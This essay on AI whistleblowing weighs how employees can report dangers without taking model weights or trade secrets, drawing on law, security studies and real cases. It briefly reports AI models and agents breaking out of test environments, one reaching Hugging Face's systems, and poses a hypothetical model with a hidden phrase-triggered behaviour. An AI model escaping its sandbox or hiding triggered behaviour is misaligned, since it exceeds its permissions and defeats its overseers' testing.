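# Reporting AI safety concerns without removing model weights or secrets

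## What is at stake when an AI employee reports a danger

Whistleblowers at AI companies are current or former workers who report dangers that the company has hidden, played down or failed to deal with. They may report to a manager, the board, a government office, a journalist or the public. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outsiders see little of what these companies learn from their own tests, so the staff are often the only people who can notice a problem.

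Proof of a danger at a frontier AI developer can harm people who have nothing to do with the company, whereas documents that prove fraud at a bank mostly harm the bank. The proof may be the model itself, the method used to produce it, a description of a security hole, or the record of a test in which the model gave instructions for making a weapon. An employee who takes such material to an official or a reporter may expose one danger and create another. Employees therefore need a way to report a concern to someone who can act on it while leaving the material in place or moving it only under controlled conditions.

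### The sensitive assets

A sensitive asset is anything a developer holds whose leak would cause harm. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are the clearest example, because anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, described weights as an AI company's crown jewels in a study of how to guard them. A thief avoids the work of training, which for a leading model took thousands of processor-years, a huge stock of data and considerable expertise. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the computing cost of running a stolen copy at under half a US cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Both figures are dated, but weights remain attractive to steal because running a copy is still far cheaper than training a model. The thief also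 escapes the restrictions and monitoring that the developer imposes on its customers, and the developer cannot recall the copy. By 2024 RAND had counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The defender's one natural advantage is that a frontier model's weights run to terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent.

Training methods take up much less space than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Some of these fill tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences and could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A thief with the computing power, data and engineers to use a stolen method can keep building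 models with it, though the method itself is not a model they can run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had obtained this method before it was published could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

The most likely buyer for such a secret is therefore a rival company or a state. Techniques that developers apply after the main training run are an exception, because many are cheap enough for a small team to use on a publicly available model. Methods also lose their value, some within weeks and some only after years, as competitors discover them or find better ones.

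Security details include where the weights are, who can reach them and which protections are missing. The public has good reason to want to know about missing protections. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani, Singer and colleagues called for more openness about how developers secure their weights, and noted that nobody outside could tell whether leading companies had adopted several recommended protections. The same information would help an intruder. Sometimes the evidence of a danger is exactly what an attacker needs. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch describe one such case in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). That year, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An employee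 who had known of the vulnerability beforehand would have had every reason to report it, but could have proved it existed only by revealing it. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, unknown vulnerabilities sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million each, depending on the platform.

A developer's own safety work can produce hazardous test results, because evaluators try to find out before release whether a model can help with, say, biological weapons. The central example in LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide for lawmakers, is a model that gives extremely effective help of this kind after a little jailbreaking (phrasing requests to get around the model's refusals). The company releases it anyway, and an employee wants to tell the government. LawAI thinks the law should obviously protect that employee, but warns that protecting *public* disclosure of dangerous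 capabilities could make it easier for criminals or foreign powers to reproduce them. The danger depends largely on which part of the record gets out. A would-be attacker could learn from a score that the model is worth attacking, while the prompts and answers behind the score may amount to instructions.

### The parties and the two measures

Four parties have a stake in any report. The reporter is the employee, former employee or contractor who raises the concern. The developer may have done wrong, but it also lawfully holds model weights and secrets that nobody should steal. The recipient is the person or body that hears the concern, and the report's value depends on whether the recipient can understand it and act on it. The public is seldom involved in the process, but it needs someone to deal with the danger and to keep the weights away from criminals.

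These interests give two measures for judging any reporting channel. The first, reporter protection, is how well the channel shields the reporter from exposure, retaliation and being ignored. Even if nobody reveals the reporter's name, a company can narrow down the suspects if it knows that only six people opened a file. Retaliation can include dismissal, a lawsuit or the loss of money already earned, and it is hard to prove. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders have no way to determine who is right.

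Being ignored belongs on the list because it also fails the reporter, who has taken risks for no result, and leaves the danger in place. Which reporting channels work is partly an empirical question. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied cases from 15 industries and concluded that whistleblower programmes do better when they pay rewards, protect people, allow anonymous reports, advise people still deciding whether to report, and have enough staff and money. Their cases run from 1978 to 2020, so the findings apply to today's frontier developers only by analogy.

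Leak risk, the second measure, is the chance that a report causes a sensitive asset to reach someone not entitled to it. The reporter may lose a laptop or send a file over an insecure connection. The recipient, such as a regulator or newspaper, may have worse security than the developer, which lets hackers steal what they could not take from the company. This is called onward leakage. A recipient may also pass material on, deliberately or through carelessness. Someone may even pretend to report a concern in order to steal the asset. These chances need to be weighed by what would leak, because leaked weights cannot be recovered, while a leaked message thread may only embarrass a few managers.

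A reporting system can easily prevent leaks or protect staff if it gives up on the other goal. A hotline that nobody trusts has no leak risk because nobody uses it. A rule that let staff post anything online without penalty would protect them from their employer but leave model weights and secrets unprotected.

The industry's best-known dispute over protecting people who report dangers began with exit contracts. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused with nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI then released a majority of past employees from the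 clauses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), and NBC Los Angeles carried its apology. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known of the provision; *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement. On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter asked AI companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up a verifiably anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, to support open criticism so long as trade secrets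 stay protected, and not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. The signatories accepted that reports should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and that concerns should go first through an adequate anonymous route once one exists. The letter made few specific allegations. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that confidentiality agreements might be the reason, so readers could not tell whether the signatories had little evidence or were barred from sharing it.

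### Why security and reporting collide

Security controls, like contracts, can obstruct an employee who wants to report a danger. Suppose that an employee finds proof of wrongdoing in a research folder and wants a copy. In a company that follows the higher levels of the scheme drawn up by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, software that has learned each user's habits flags the visit to the folder as unusual. Other software monitors outgoing transfers and blocks the file. The company bans removable drives and restricts screen capture, and guards may search bags at the door. If a copy still gets out, markers unique to each user can show whose copy it was. Some documents may also be canary traps, versions with small deliberate alterations that identify the leaker when they surface. An honest reporter who shares one would also be sharing its false details, which the company could point to in order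 to discredit the rest.

These controls serve a real security purpose. Several of them appear at the third of the scheme's five levels, which is meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, including "disgruntled employees". The scheme is a benchmark based on published sources and the judgement of twenty experts, so it describes what a well-defended developer would do but doesn't measure how many do it. Those experts worried most about human weaknesses, from bribery to careless talk. The scheme also treats any transfer to an unauthorised party as a breach, even if the sender was authorised to see the material and regardless of motive. The software treats a person gathering evidence the same way as a person stealing for a competitor.

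A law that excuses anyone who copies material to report a danger could also protect theft if it were too broad. LawAI explains that a company could hire a competitor's engineer, have the engineer bring the weights and training secrets, and claim protection by saying the disclosure concerned safety. Developers would then have less reason to invest in research that a competitor could take so easily. Whistleblower laws in the United States and the European Union, and an American immunity for some confidential disclosures of trade secrets, partly distinguish honest reporters from thieves. But the copied file looks the same in either case, so a workable rule cannot rely only on a claim of good motive and has to consider what the person took, how much of it, and where it went.

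Security and whistleblowing do not conflict entirely. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list whistleblower reporting and protection among the security measures for their second level, well below the searches and canary traps, plausibly because an employee with a safe place to take a concern has less reason to take documents home. Bommasani and colleagues, writing about public policy, argue that a clear reporting process can serve accountability while limiting the disclosure of trade secrets and the misuse of dangerous information. They also argue that developers are still far from the point where any gain in openness must reduce security. If they are right, reporting channels could improve both openness and security, or at least improve one without harming the other.

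### Four test cases

The four cases that follow are invented. They differ in where the proof lies and in what would escape along with it.

In Case A, an evaluator tests how well a new model can help with biological weapons, and the model scores high. The company's published safety document gives a lower score. The proof is in the run log (the automatic record of the test) and a message thread in which a manager asks for the change. The parts that prove the change are short and would not help anyone make a weapon, but the log also contains the test questions and the model's answers.

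In Case B, an engineer suspects that a model has hidden behaviour. It seems to answer safely in tests but quite differently when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. No document records this, so the only way to show it is to run the model, probably many times. Taking the proof out of the building would therefore mean taking the weights. The engineer may also be mistaken, and nobody will know until someone with access tests the model.

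In Case C, the danger is a training method that the company counts among its most valuable trade secrets. A researcher concludes that the method makes models far better at breaking into computer systems, and that a small team could afford to apply it to a model anyone can download. Explaining the danger would nearly amount to explaining how to carry out the method, and anyone expert enough to judge the warning would also be expert enough to use the method.

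In Case D, a government agency buys a model and asks its developer to remove safety limits that the developer has publicly promised to keep. An employee on the contract sees tests in which the altered model fails badly, and sees that the agency's officials know. The proof is a handful of emails and a page of results. The employee has trouble finding someone to give it to, because the agency that would normally hear such a complaint is a party to the conduct, and other officials may be reluctant to oppose the agency.

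## The argument for taking documents, premise by premise

An employee who finds a danger could describe it to an official and leave every file where it is. The case for copying the files first runs as follows:

1. Credibility: recipients act only on documents, never on a reporter's word alone.
2. Preservation: the company, or its routine deletion of old files, will alter or destroy evidence left inside.
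3. Access: outsiders cannot reach the evidence while it stays there.
4. Insurance: copies in hand make the reporter harder to ignore and harder to punish.
5. Therefore a reporter must take documents.

The credibility premise explains why documents are needed. The preservation and access premises each rule out the obvious alternative, which is that an investigator collects them from the company, because the investigator needs both surviving records and a way to reach them. The insurance premise is separate, since a reporter may want copies for self-defence even after an investigator has seen everything. To block the conclusion, a critic therefore has to refute either credibility or both preservation and access, and must also answer insurance.

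Each design for reporting without taking sensitive assets targets one of these premises. Minimum-necessary disclosure, which gives recipients only what they need to act, targets the credibility premise. Preservation duties and hash commitments (short fingerprints that later reveal any change to a record) target preservation. Inspections, reading rooms and government offices with cleared staff target access. Filter teams do too, because a company has less reason to keep investigators out if someone first removes what they should not see. Ombudspersons weaken the insurance premise by giving the reporter an ally who can press the matter, and escrow weakens it by leaving a dated copy of the report with a third party.

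### What Haugen's documents could prove

Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook in 2021 fit the argument closely. Facebook had recruited her in 2019 as a product manager on a 200-person team that guarded against election interference, according to Fortune (2021). She said in CBS News' *Whistleblower* that she had watched colleague after colleague wear themselves out trying to fix the company's problems from within. She decided to copy enough internal research that "no one can question that this is real", and secretly took tens of thousands of pages. She left in May 2021. The pages became the basis of a Wall Street Journal series, according to Axios' *Facebook whistleblower's moment* (2021). She also gave them to Congress and to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, according to CBS News' *Highlights from 60 Minutes' interview with the Facebook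 whistleblower*.

The pages could prove what Facebook's own staff had found. DW reported that the company knew Instagram was harming teenage girls' body image, and that it penalized celebrities under a different system from everyone else. CBS News described a July 2019 document, "Carol's Journey to QAnon", about an experiment in which a Facebook researcher set up a dummy account and followed whatever the site suggested. Within a few days, the account's feed contained only conspiracy theories, lies and graphic content. If Haugen had only described this experiment, Facebook could have denied that it took place, and nobody outside the company could have told who was right.

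The documents also left some things unproven. One dummy account does not show what the average user sees, and a research memo does not show who read it or why managers made their decisions. Haugen inferred her main charge, that Facebook repeatedly put profit ahead of safety, from the documents, and WSVN reported that the company pushed back aggressively. A reporter also chooses which pages to copy, so readers may wonder what the rest would show. Copying more pages eases that suspicion, which is one reason the credibility premise encourages reporters to take many documents, raising the risk of a leak.

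Haugen's standing, as well as her documents, helped persuade people. Axios called her complaints largely familiar but thought her standing as a former member of the team concerned gave them specificity and depth. Because her documents and her standing became public together, it is impossible to tell from her case how persuasive either would have been alone. The political effect of her case is also hard to isolate. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, says her testimony directly shaped the European Union's Digital Services Act, but the European Commission had proposed that law in December 2020, before she copied anything.

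A comparable case has since come from X and xAI, the companies behind the chatbot Grok. In February 2026 the Washington Post drew on internal documents from more than half a dozen of their former employees. According to AIWI's summary of the story, safety staff had repeatedly warned managers that the companies' AI tools could produce sexual images of children, and the safety organisation had only two or three people for most of 2025. French police raided xAI's offices days after the story was published. AIWI credits the disclosures with providing key evidence for regulators, but the police had probably decided on the raid before the story came out, since raids take planning.

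Warnings to managers and staffing figures would not help anyone copy Grok, just as the QAnon memo would not help anyone build a rival to Facebook. These cases support taking *some* documents, but they don't show that a reporter needs to take a sensitive asset.

### Warnings without documents

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. In his thread, which the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ printed in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he said he had spent three years working on pretraining (the main stage of training a model) at OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, that the thread had more than 115 million views by the next day.

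Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners later. So by his own account, he had no misconduct of that kind to document. Instead of documents, he offered a financial sacrifice by leaving two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. He could then say that he no longer gained from talking up the company's value, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

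Coxon said that executives and senior researchers choose careful words for the press and admit their fears in private. Internal messages could have proved this, but his colleagues confirmed much of it without them. KSL quotes Evan Hubinger, a more senior Anthropic employee: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" KSL reports that he put the chance of this over the next decade below 10%, while The Irish Times reports that he put it above 10%. According to a New York Times article carried by The Irish Times, another employee wrote in a staff group chat that Coxon had said "what we've all been saying". When a claim is about what people believe, colleagues who speak up can provide the evidence that documents would have provided.

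David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI that autumn, had been closer to the evidence. He had helped draft the company's preparedness framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He wanted safeguards like those at nuclear power plants and busy airports, where several layers of protection stop one person's error from causing a disaster. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* traces his concerns to recent incidents, already public, in which AI agents broke out of their test environments. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models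 back when it needs to slow down.

Robinson's experience is a good reason to take his judgement seriously, but no single record could show whether he or OpenAI was right about the proper level of care. By contrast, if someone alleged that OpenAI had changed a particular score in one of those 12 reports, an investigator would know which log to ask for.

These examples show the difference between two kinds of report. A warning about general danger is a judgement about where a technology or company is heading. People assess it by the argument, the public evidence and the speaker's expertise. Internal files can show that staff share the fear, but not that it is correct. An allegation of specific misconduct is a claim that particular people did something that broke a rule or contradicted what they had told others, and a record can often settle it. The altered test score in Case A is an example.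 Case C, the training method that makes models better at breaking into computers, fits neither description well, because the danger is specific and technical but nobody has necessarily done anything wrong.

Recipients do respond to general warnings that arrive without documents. Within days of Coxon's posts, members of Congress from both sides, including Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, had called for investigations, The Irish Times reported. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development, and the heads of rival companies agreed with him. Coxon's posts were not the only cause. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and in the same month, according to KSL, nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to regulate the technology. The practical results were modest. In late November OpenAI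 and Anthropic were still developing more powerful systems, The New Voice of Ukraine reported in *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*.

The credibility premise is therefore false for general warnings. It is closer to true for allegations of misconduct, because no fair regulator would punish a company on one employee's word. But a regulator can start an inquiry before it has proof. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a guide from the law firm Debevoise, describes the test for SEC awards under US federal law. The SEC may pay a whistleblower 10 to 30% of the money it collects if the penalties exceed $1 million and the person supplied "original, timely, and credible information" that led to a successful case. A pointer, which describes where the evidence is without including it, could plausibly meet this test if investigators used it to find the proof.

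Whether they would follow it depends partly on how busy they are. Beri and Baker note that the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and that only 47 whistleblowers received an award. They also cite an estimate that the office has 30 to 50 people to sift tips, which would mean 500 to 830 tips per person each year, or a few hours per tip. Officials with so little time will tend to favour tips that come with documents. A reporter who believes that nobody acts without documents may be right about an understaffed office, but the belief would be less true if the office had more staff.

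### Whether investigators can find the evidence later

The preservation premise is most plausible when there is little evidence. In Case A, one message thread shows the manager asking for a lower score, and somebody could delete it in seconds. Misconduct that continues for months leaves many traces in different people's files and keeps producing new ones, so one deletion is less likely to ruin an inquiry. In Case B, the evidence of the hidden behaviour is the model itself. If the company retrains or retires that version before anyone tests it, no document the reporter has kept will bring the behaviour back. The argument would then imply that the engineer should take the weights, which is the outcome that every reporting channel should prevent.

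Employees normally lose their logins when they leave, so a person who resigns to speak freely can no longer reach the evidence. Haugen downloaded her pages before she left. According to Fortune, she later told a Senate committee that "almost no one outside of Facebook knows what happens inside Facebook".

That was a fair description of the public's position, but the law can give officials more access. US inspectors entered the laboratory of Theranos, a blood-testing company, after a former employee complained to their agency. Companies also invite outsiders in, as OpenAI did when it brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. An invitation gives weaker access than a legal right, because the company can withdraw it and decide what its staff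 may tell the visitors.

### Copies as insurance

A dispute over dealings with outside safety groups, including METR, bears on the insurance premise. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, and said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. In an open letter, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also denied being the source of a press story about OpenAI's new, harder-to-monitor model designs, and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

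OpenAI rejected this account. As CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, the company said that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. Outsiders do not have the evidence to choose between the two versions. By both accounts, the researchers were not collecting proof for a regulator, so their case does not directly test the premise. It does show how an employer can dismiss someone over how they handled information without mentioning the concern behind it. An employee with copied files at home would be far more exposed to that charge than someone who had removed the sensitive details first.

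Copied documents work better as insurance against being ignored than against being punished. If the first recipient ignores a reporter, the reporter can take the same pages to another, and Haugen's pages reached a regulator, Congress and a newspaper. Copies can both help and hurt a reporter who faces punishment. A copied message can prove in court that the concern was genuine, but copying it gives the company its own complaint against the reporter. Copies can also reveal who made them. Among the 30 cases that Beri and Baker studied, four people sought anonymity, and two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost it. Both had leaked classified documents. The source of the Panama Papers, a huge leak of files on offshore companies, stayed anonymous. These cases are too few to establish a rate, but they don't support the idea that holding documents keeps a person safe.

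### What thirty earlier cases suggest

Beri and Baker's study is the best available check on how such reports unfold. They drew their 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers from Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. For each case they spent 90 to 180 minutes reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields. Where the sources didn't show whether some cases had a feature, they gave a range, from the figure if none of those cases had it to the figure if all of them did.

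Half of the 30 people made their first report outside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last report outside it. Only 13% sought anonymity. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, most often harassment or unjust dismissal, and reporting damaged the careers of between 43% and 57%.

The study does not show whether documents made a difference. Its fields cover the whistleblower, the organisation, the wrongdoing, the act of reporting, the whistleblower's relationships to the organisation and to the wrongdoing, and motives. Beri and Baker do not mention documents when describing any of these groups of fields, and they do not compare people who took documents with people who did not. A researcher could add a field for documents to their public dataset and test the credibility and insurance premises against the same 30 cases.

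The sample has other weaknesses, most of which Beri and Baker point out. It contains only reports that succeeded, so it cannot show what separates them from reports that nobody acted on. If many people reported without documents and failed, the lists would not include them. The cases are also famous, which probably explains the low figure for anonymity, since a named person makes a better story. Fame may have raised the figure for retaliation too, because dismissals attract coverage. Nearly three quarters of the cases are American.

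With those limits in mind, several of the findings support reporting channels that leave evidence in place. At least 77% of the sample reported while still employed, and at least 90% understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. Such people can tell an investigator what to look for and where. In 80% of cases the wrongdoing was ongoing, so an inspector who arrived promptly could have expected to find recent evidence of it.

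AIWI reports a similar movement towards outside recipients in its own collection of AI and technology cases, where most people raised their concerns internally first and usually went outside after that failed. A company can keep the evidence on its premises, but if it also tries to keep the *report* there, it should expect many reporters to go elsewhere and take whatever they think an outsider will demand. A channel that keeps evidence inside the company therefore needs an outside recipient who can have that evidence examined.

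That recipient also has to seem likely to act. Beri and Baker could judge in only 17 cases whether reporters were discouraged by doubt that anyone would act, and in 12 they were. All 12 reported anyway. The sample excludes people who stayed silent because of the same doubt, so the true deterrent effect is probably larger.

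## Disclosing no more than the report needs

Minimum-necessary disclosure means giving a recipient only what they need to understand a concern and act on it. How much they need depends on what they have to decide next. An official deciding whether to open an inquiry needs to know what happened, why it matters and where to look. Proof is needed later, when officials decide whether to fine the company, but by then they can usually demand it from the company.

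A reporter who follows minimum-necessary disclosure starts with nothing and adds a detail only if the recipient needs it. Someone redacting a document starts with the whole file and blacks out what looks dangerous, so anything they overlook is disclosed. A reporter following minimum-necessary disclosure may still send a redacted page, or may send no page at all. But they have to include enough for the recipient to act on, and "Something is badly wrong with the new model" is too vague for that.

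### The disclosure ladder

A report can contain five kinds of material. Each row of the table hands over more than the one above it.

| What the reporter gives | What the recipient can do with it | What escapes if it leaks | How far it identifies the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description in words | Judge how serious the matter is, question the reporter, decide whether to open an inquiry | The existence of a danger and its general nature | A little if many people knew of the danger, a lot if few did |
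| Pointers (run numbers, dates, file names, witnesses) | Demand particular records and interview particular people | Names and labels, of little use to anyone without access to the company's systems | Often more than a description, because access logs show who opened a file |
| Redacted extracts | Check the central claim and put it to witnesses | The quoted passages and anything the redaction missed | Copying leaves a trace, and the extract may carry hidden markers |
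| Whole documents | Read the context and find things the reporter missed | Everything in them, including hazardous test questions and answers | More markers, and large downloads stand out |
| Code or weights | Run the model or apply the method | A working model or method that the company cannot recall | Copying sets off the company's strongest alarms |

Employees can often convey a danger by describing it, without revealing a trade secret. In *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) argue that a company's safety testing method could be a trade secret if it gives the company an edge, but that a test result, such as a finding of substantial risk, may not be. They campaign for whistleblower protection, and a court might disagree about a particular result.

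Moving from a description to pointers makes a report much more useful and adds little leak risk. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explained why in its notes on the health-privacy rule, reprinted by the law firm Bricker in *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. Critics had told HHS that hospital staff could report wrongdoing without identifying patients. HHS agreed that they often could, but said that investigators sometimes need names to obtain records. Courts throw out a subpoena, a legal order to hand over records, if the agency can't explain why those particular records matter. Demanding a mass of files to find a few fraudulent ones costs too much and would probably fail in court.

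An employee of an AI company can often be specific while revealing less sensitive information than a nurse would. A nurse identifies a record by the patient's name, which the privacy rule exists to protect, but a run number means nothing to anyone who can't log in to the company's systems.

A disclosure that would do less harm if leaked isn't always safer for the reporter. A pointer to a rarely opened file may expose the reporter more than ten pages of a memo that went to the whole company. Article 16 of *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the European Union's whistleblower law, forbids the staff who handle a report from revealing the reporter's name, or any information from which someone could deduce it, without the reporter's explicit consent. An exception applies where the law requires disclosure for an investigation or a court case. But an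 investigator who asks a company for one particular file still reveals which file is of interest. Asking for a wider set of records, such as every test from the same month, makes that file harder to identify, but the request is harder to justify.

Disclosing code or weights by mistake may do permanent harm. Rowe (2007) imagines a software company whose source code appears on the internet. The company had done its best to keep the code secret, but a court finds that it is no longer a trade secret and refuses to stop a rival from using it. The company loses market share. If the files were model weights, criminals could download them and ignore any court order.

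### How much Case A needs

The evaluator in Case A can begin by telling an official that the model's score on help with biological weapons was higher than the score in the published safety document, and that a manager asked for the change. This description contains no test questions or answers, and the official can compare it with the published document and see why it matters. But if the official asked the company about it, managers could deny everything and delete the message thread.

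The evaluator can make that harder by adding pointers: the run number, the date of the test, the name and date of the thread, and the names of colleagues who saw the score. An official with the power to demand records can then ask for the run's records and the thread, and check them against the document. If the report goes to such an official, the evaluator can stop here without taking any file out of the company. The main risk is that the pointers could identify the evaluator, since the thread may have had only four members. The evaluator can reduce this risk by pointing to somewhere more people saw the score, such as a results page open to the whole safety team.

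An extract may be justified if the recipient has no power to demand records, or if the thread might disappear before anyone acts. The evaluator needs only the manager's message and the log line with the run number, date and score. Retyping them removes some kinds of hidden marker, but a retyped extract is little stronger as evidence than the evaluator's word. It still helps, because an investigator can search the company's records for the exact wording.

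Nobody needs the model weights to show that a manager changed a number, and the whole log matters only if the company admits the change and defends it. Managers might say they were correcting an error because the grading software had counted harmless answers as dangerous. An expert would have to read the questions and answers to settle that, but the investigator can get the log from the company, which by then has acknowledged the log. If the log goes to an agency, a filter team can remove the hazardous parts before the investigators see it.

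### Three legal standards

The phrase "minimum necessary" comes from the US health-privacy rule, which does not bind whistleblowers. The rule requires organisations such as hospitals and insurers to make reasonable efforts to limit the patient information they share to the "minimum necessary to accomplish the intended purpose" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017). The limit doesn't apply when they give records to the Department of Health and Human Services so that it can check their compliance.

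Under a separate provision, a hospital does not break the privacy rule if an employee discloses patient information in the good-faith belief that the hospital has acted unlawfully, has violated professional or clinical standards, or may be endangering patients, workers or the public. This applies only if the employee gives the information to a health oversight agency, a public health authority, an accreditation body or their own lawyer. Some commenters wanted HHS to limit these employees to the minimum necessary information too. Bricker records that HHS refused because it regulated hospitals rather than whistleblowers and did not want to create a new barrier for them.

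The provision mainly protects the hospital and helps the employee only indirectly. HHS requires hospitals to discipline staff for improper disclosures, but not for disclosures this provision covers. It also said hospitals may not use the privacy rule to punish whistleblowers, but left open what hospitals could do to them under other laws.

EU law limits how much a whistleblower may disclose. Under Article 21, in the Directive's *Chapter VI Protection Measures* (2020), people who report a breach of EU law are not liable for breaking confidentiality if they had "reasonable grounds to believe" that disclosing the information was necessary to reveal the breach. The same test applies to trade secrets, and a disclosure that passes it is lawful. The Directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, exclude from this protection "superfluous information" that the reporter had no such grounds for revealing.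 The recitals are less strict about how the reporter obtained the evidence. Copying documents, taking them off the premises or reading a co-worker's email brings no liability unless the act is itself a crime, as hacking is. If the company sues over the disclosure, it must prove that the reporter failed to meet the conditions.

An engineer who copied one email thread to reveal a breach would probably pass the EU test. If the engineer also copied the weights, they would have to explain what the weights revealed that the emails did not. The test can also protect someone who goes public, for example because the authorities took no appropriate action in time or because the danger is imminent. If that person misjudges what is necessary, the excess material becomes public too.

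The U.S. Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from liability under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". This immunity now appears in the U.S. Code's *Exceptions to prohibitions* (2018), which also covers some court filings in a separate clause. The conditions restrict who may receive the secret and for what purpose, but they set no explicit limit on quantity, so an employee who hands over a whole document where one page would do may still be immune.

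The immunity covers disclosures to officials at every level of government. The employee in Case D is concerned about a federal agency, so if they suspect a violation of law, they can take the trade secrets that prove it to a different agency or a state official. Other laws apply if the material is classified.

Under *Title 18* of the U.S. Code, the immunity does not excuse "unlawful access of material by unauthorized means", so an employee can't break into a restricted folder and then rely on the immunity. It also covers only trade secret law, so the company could still argue that the employee broke a contract.

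An honest reporter has less reason to fear criminal prosecution than a lawsuit. The offences in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* and the section that follows it include copying or downloading a trade secret without permission, and ordinary theft of trade secrets carries up to ten years in prison. But to prove ordinary theft, prosecutors have to show that the person intended or knew that the offence would injure the owner, and meant to benefit someone else economically, an aim few honest reporters have.

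### Dangers that break no law

The American immunity requires a suspected violation of law, but an AI company can create a serious danger without breaking the law. If a company can legally release a model that helps people make biological weapons, an employee who gives the government trade secrets about it has no immunity. Wilson and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that no law specifically governed the development of dangerous AI.

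Employees have therefore tried to make their concerns fit other laws. According to Wilson and colleagues, OpenAI employees complained to the SEC in July 2024, arguing in part that the company had misled investors by failing to meet its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues point out that, under this argument, employees of a company that made no safety commitments would have no protection for reporting the same danger. The evaluator in Case A could try a similar argument because the company published a false score, but the engineer in Case B, who suspects that a model has hidden behaviour, has no false statement to report.

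The gap is narrower in Europe. Under the Directive, a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, and a reporter may act on a reasonable suspicion that a breach is very likely to occur. But the rule must fall within an area of EU law that the Directive covers, such as product safety, unless a member state protects more. The American health-privacy provision has no such gap, because a danger to patients, workers or the public is enough.

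Wilson and colleagues want Congress to extend the trade secret immunity to information about significant risks to public welfare. They also support the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill to protect AI workers who report. LawAI suggests protecting people who believe in good faith that they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger, and notes that Illinois already uses a similar test for employees in general. Danger is harder to judge than illegality, so this test would cover more mistaken reports. Without a change like these, employees who report a lawful danger have the strongest legal reason to only describe it and point to the evidence, because such a report may contain no trade secret.

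### Allowing for honest mistakes

A reporter does not know what an investigator will need. The evaluator in Case A may think the score is the important part, whereas a lawyer may care more about who approved the published document. If the recipient can ask for more later, the reporter doesn't have to guess. The Directive requires authorities to have trained staff who keep in touch with reporters and request further information where necessary. This helps less when the reporter has resigned and lost access, or reported anonymously and left no way to reply. Someone about to resign can prepare by writing down pointers, which may fit on a single page.

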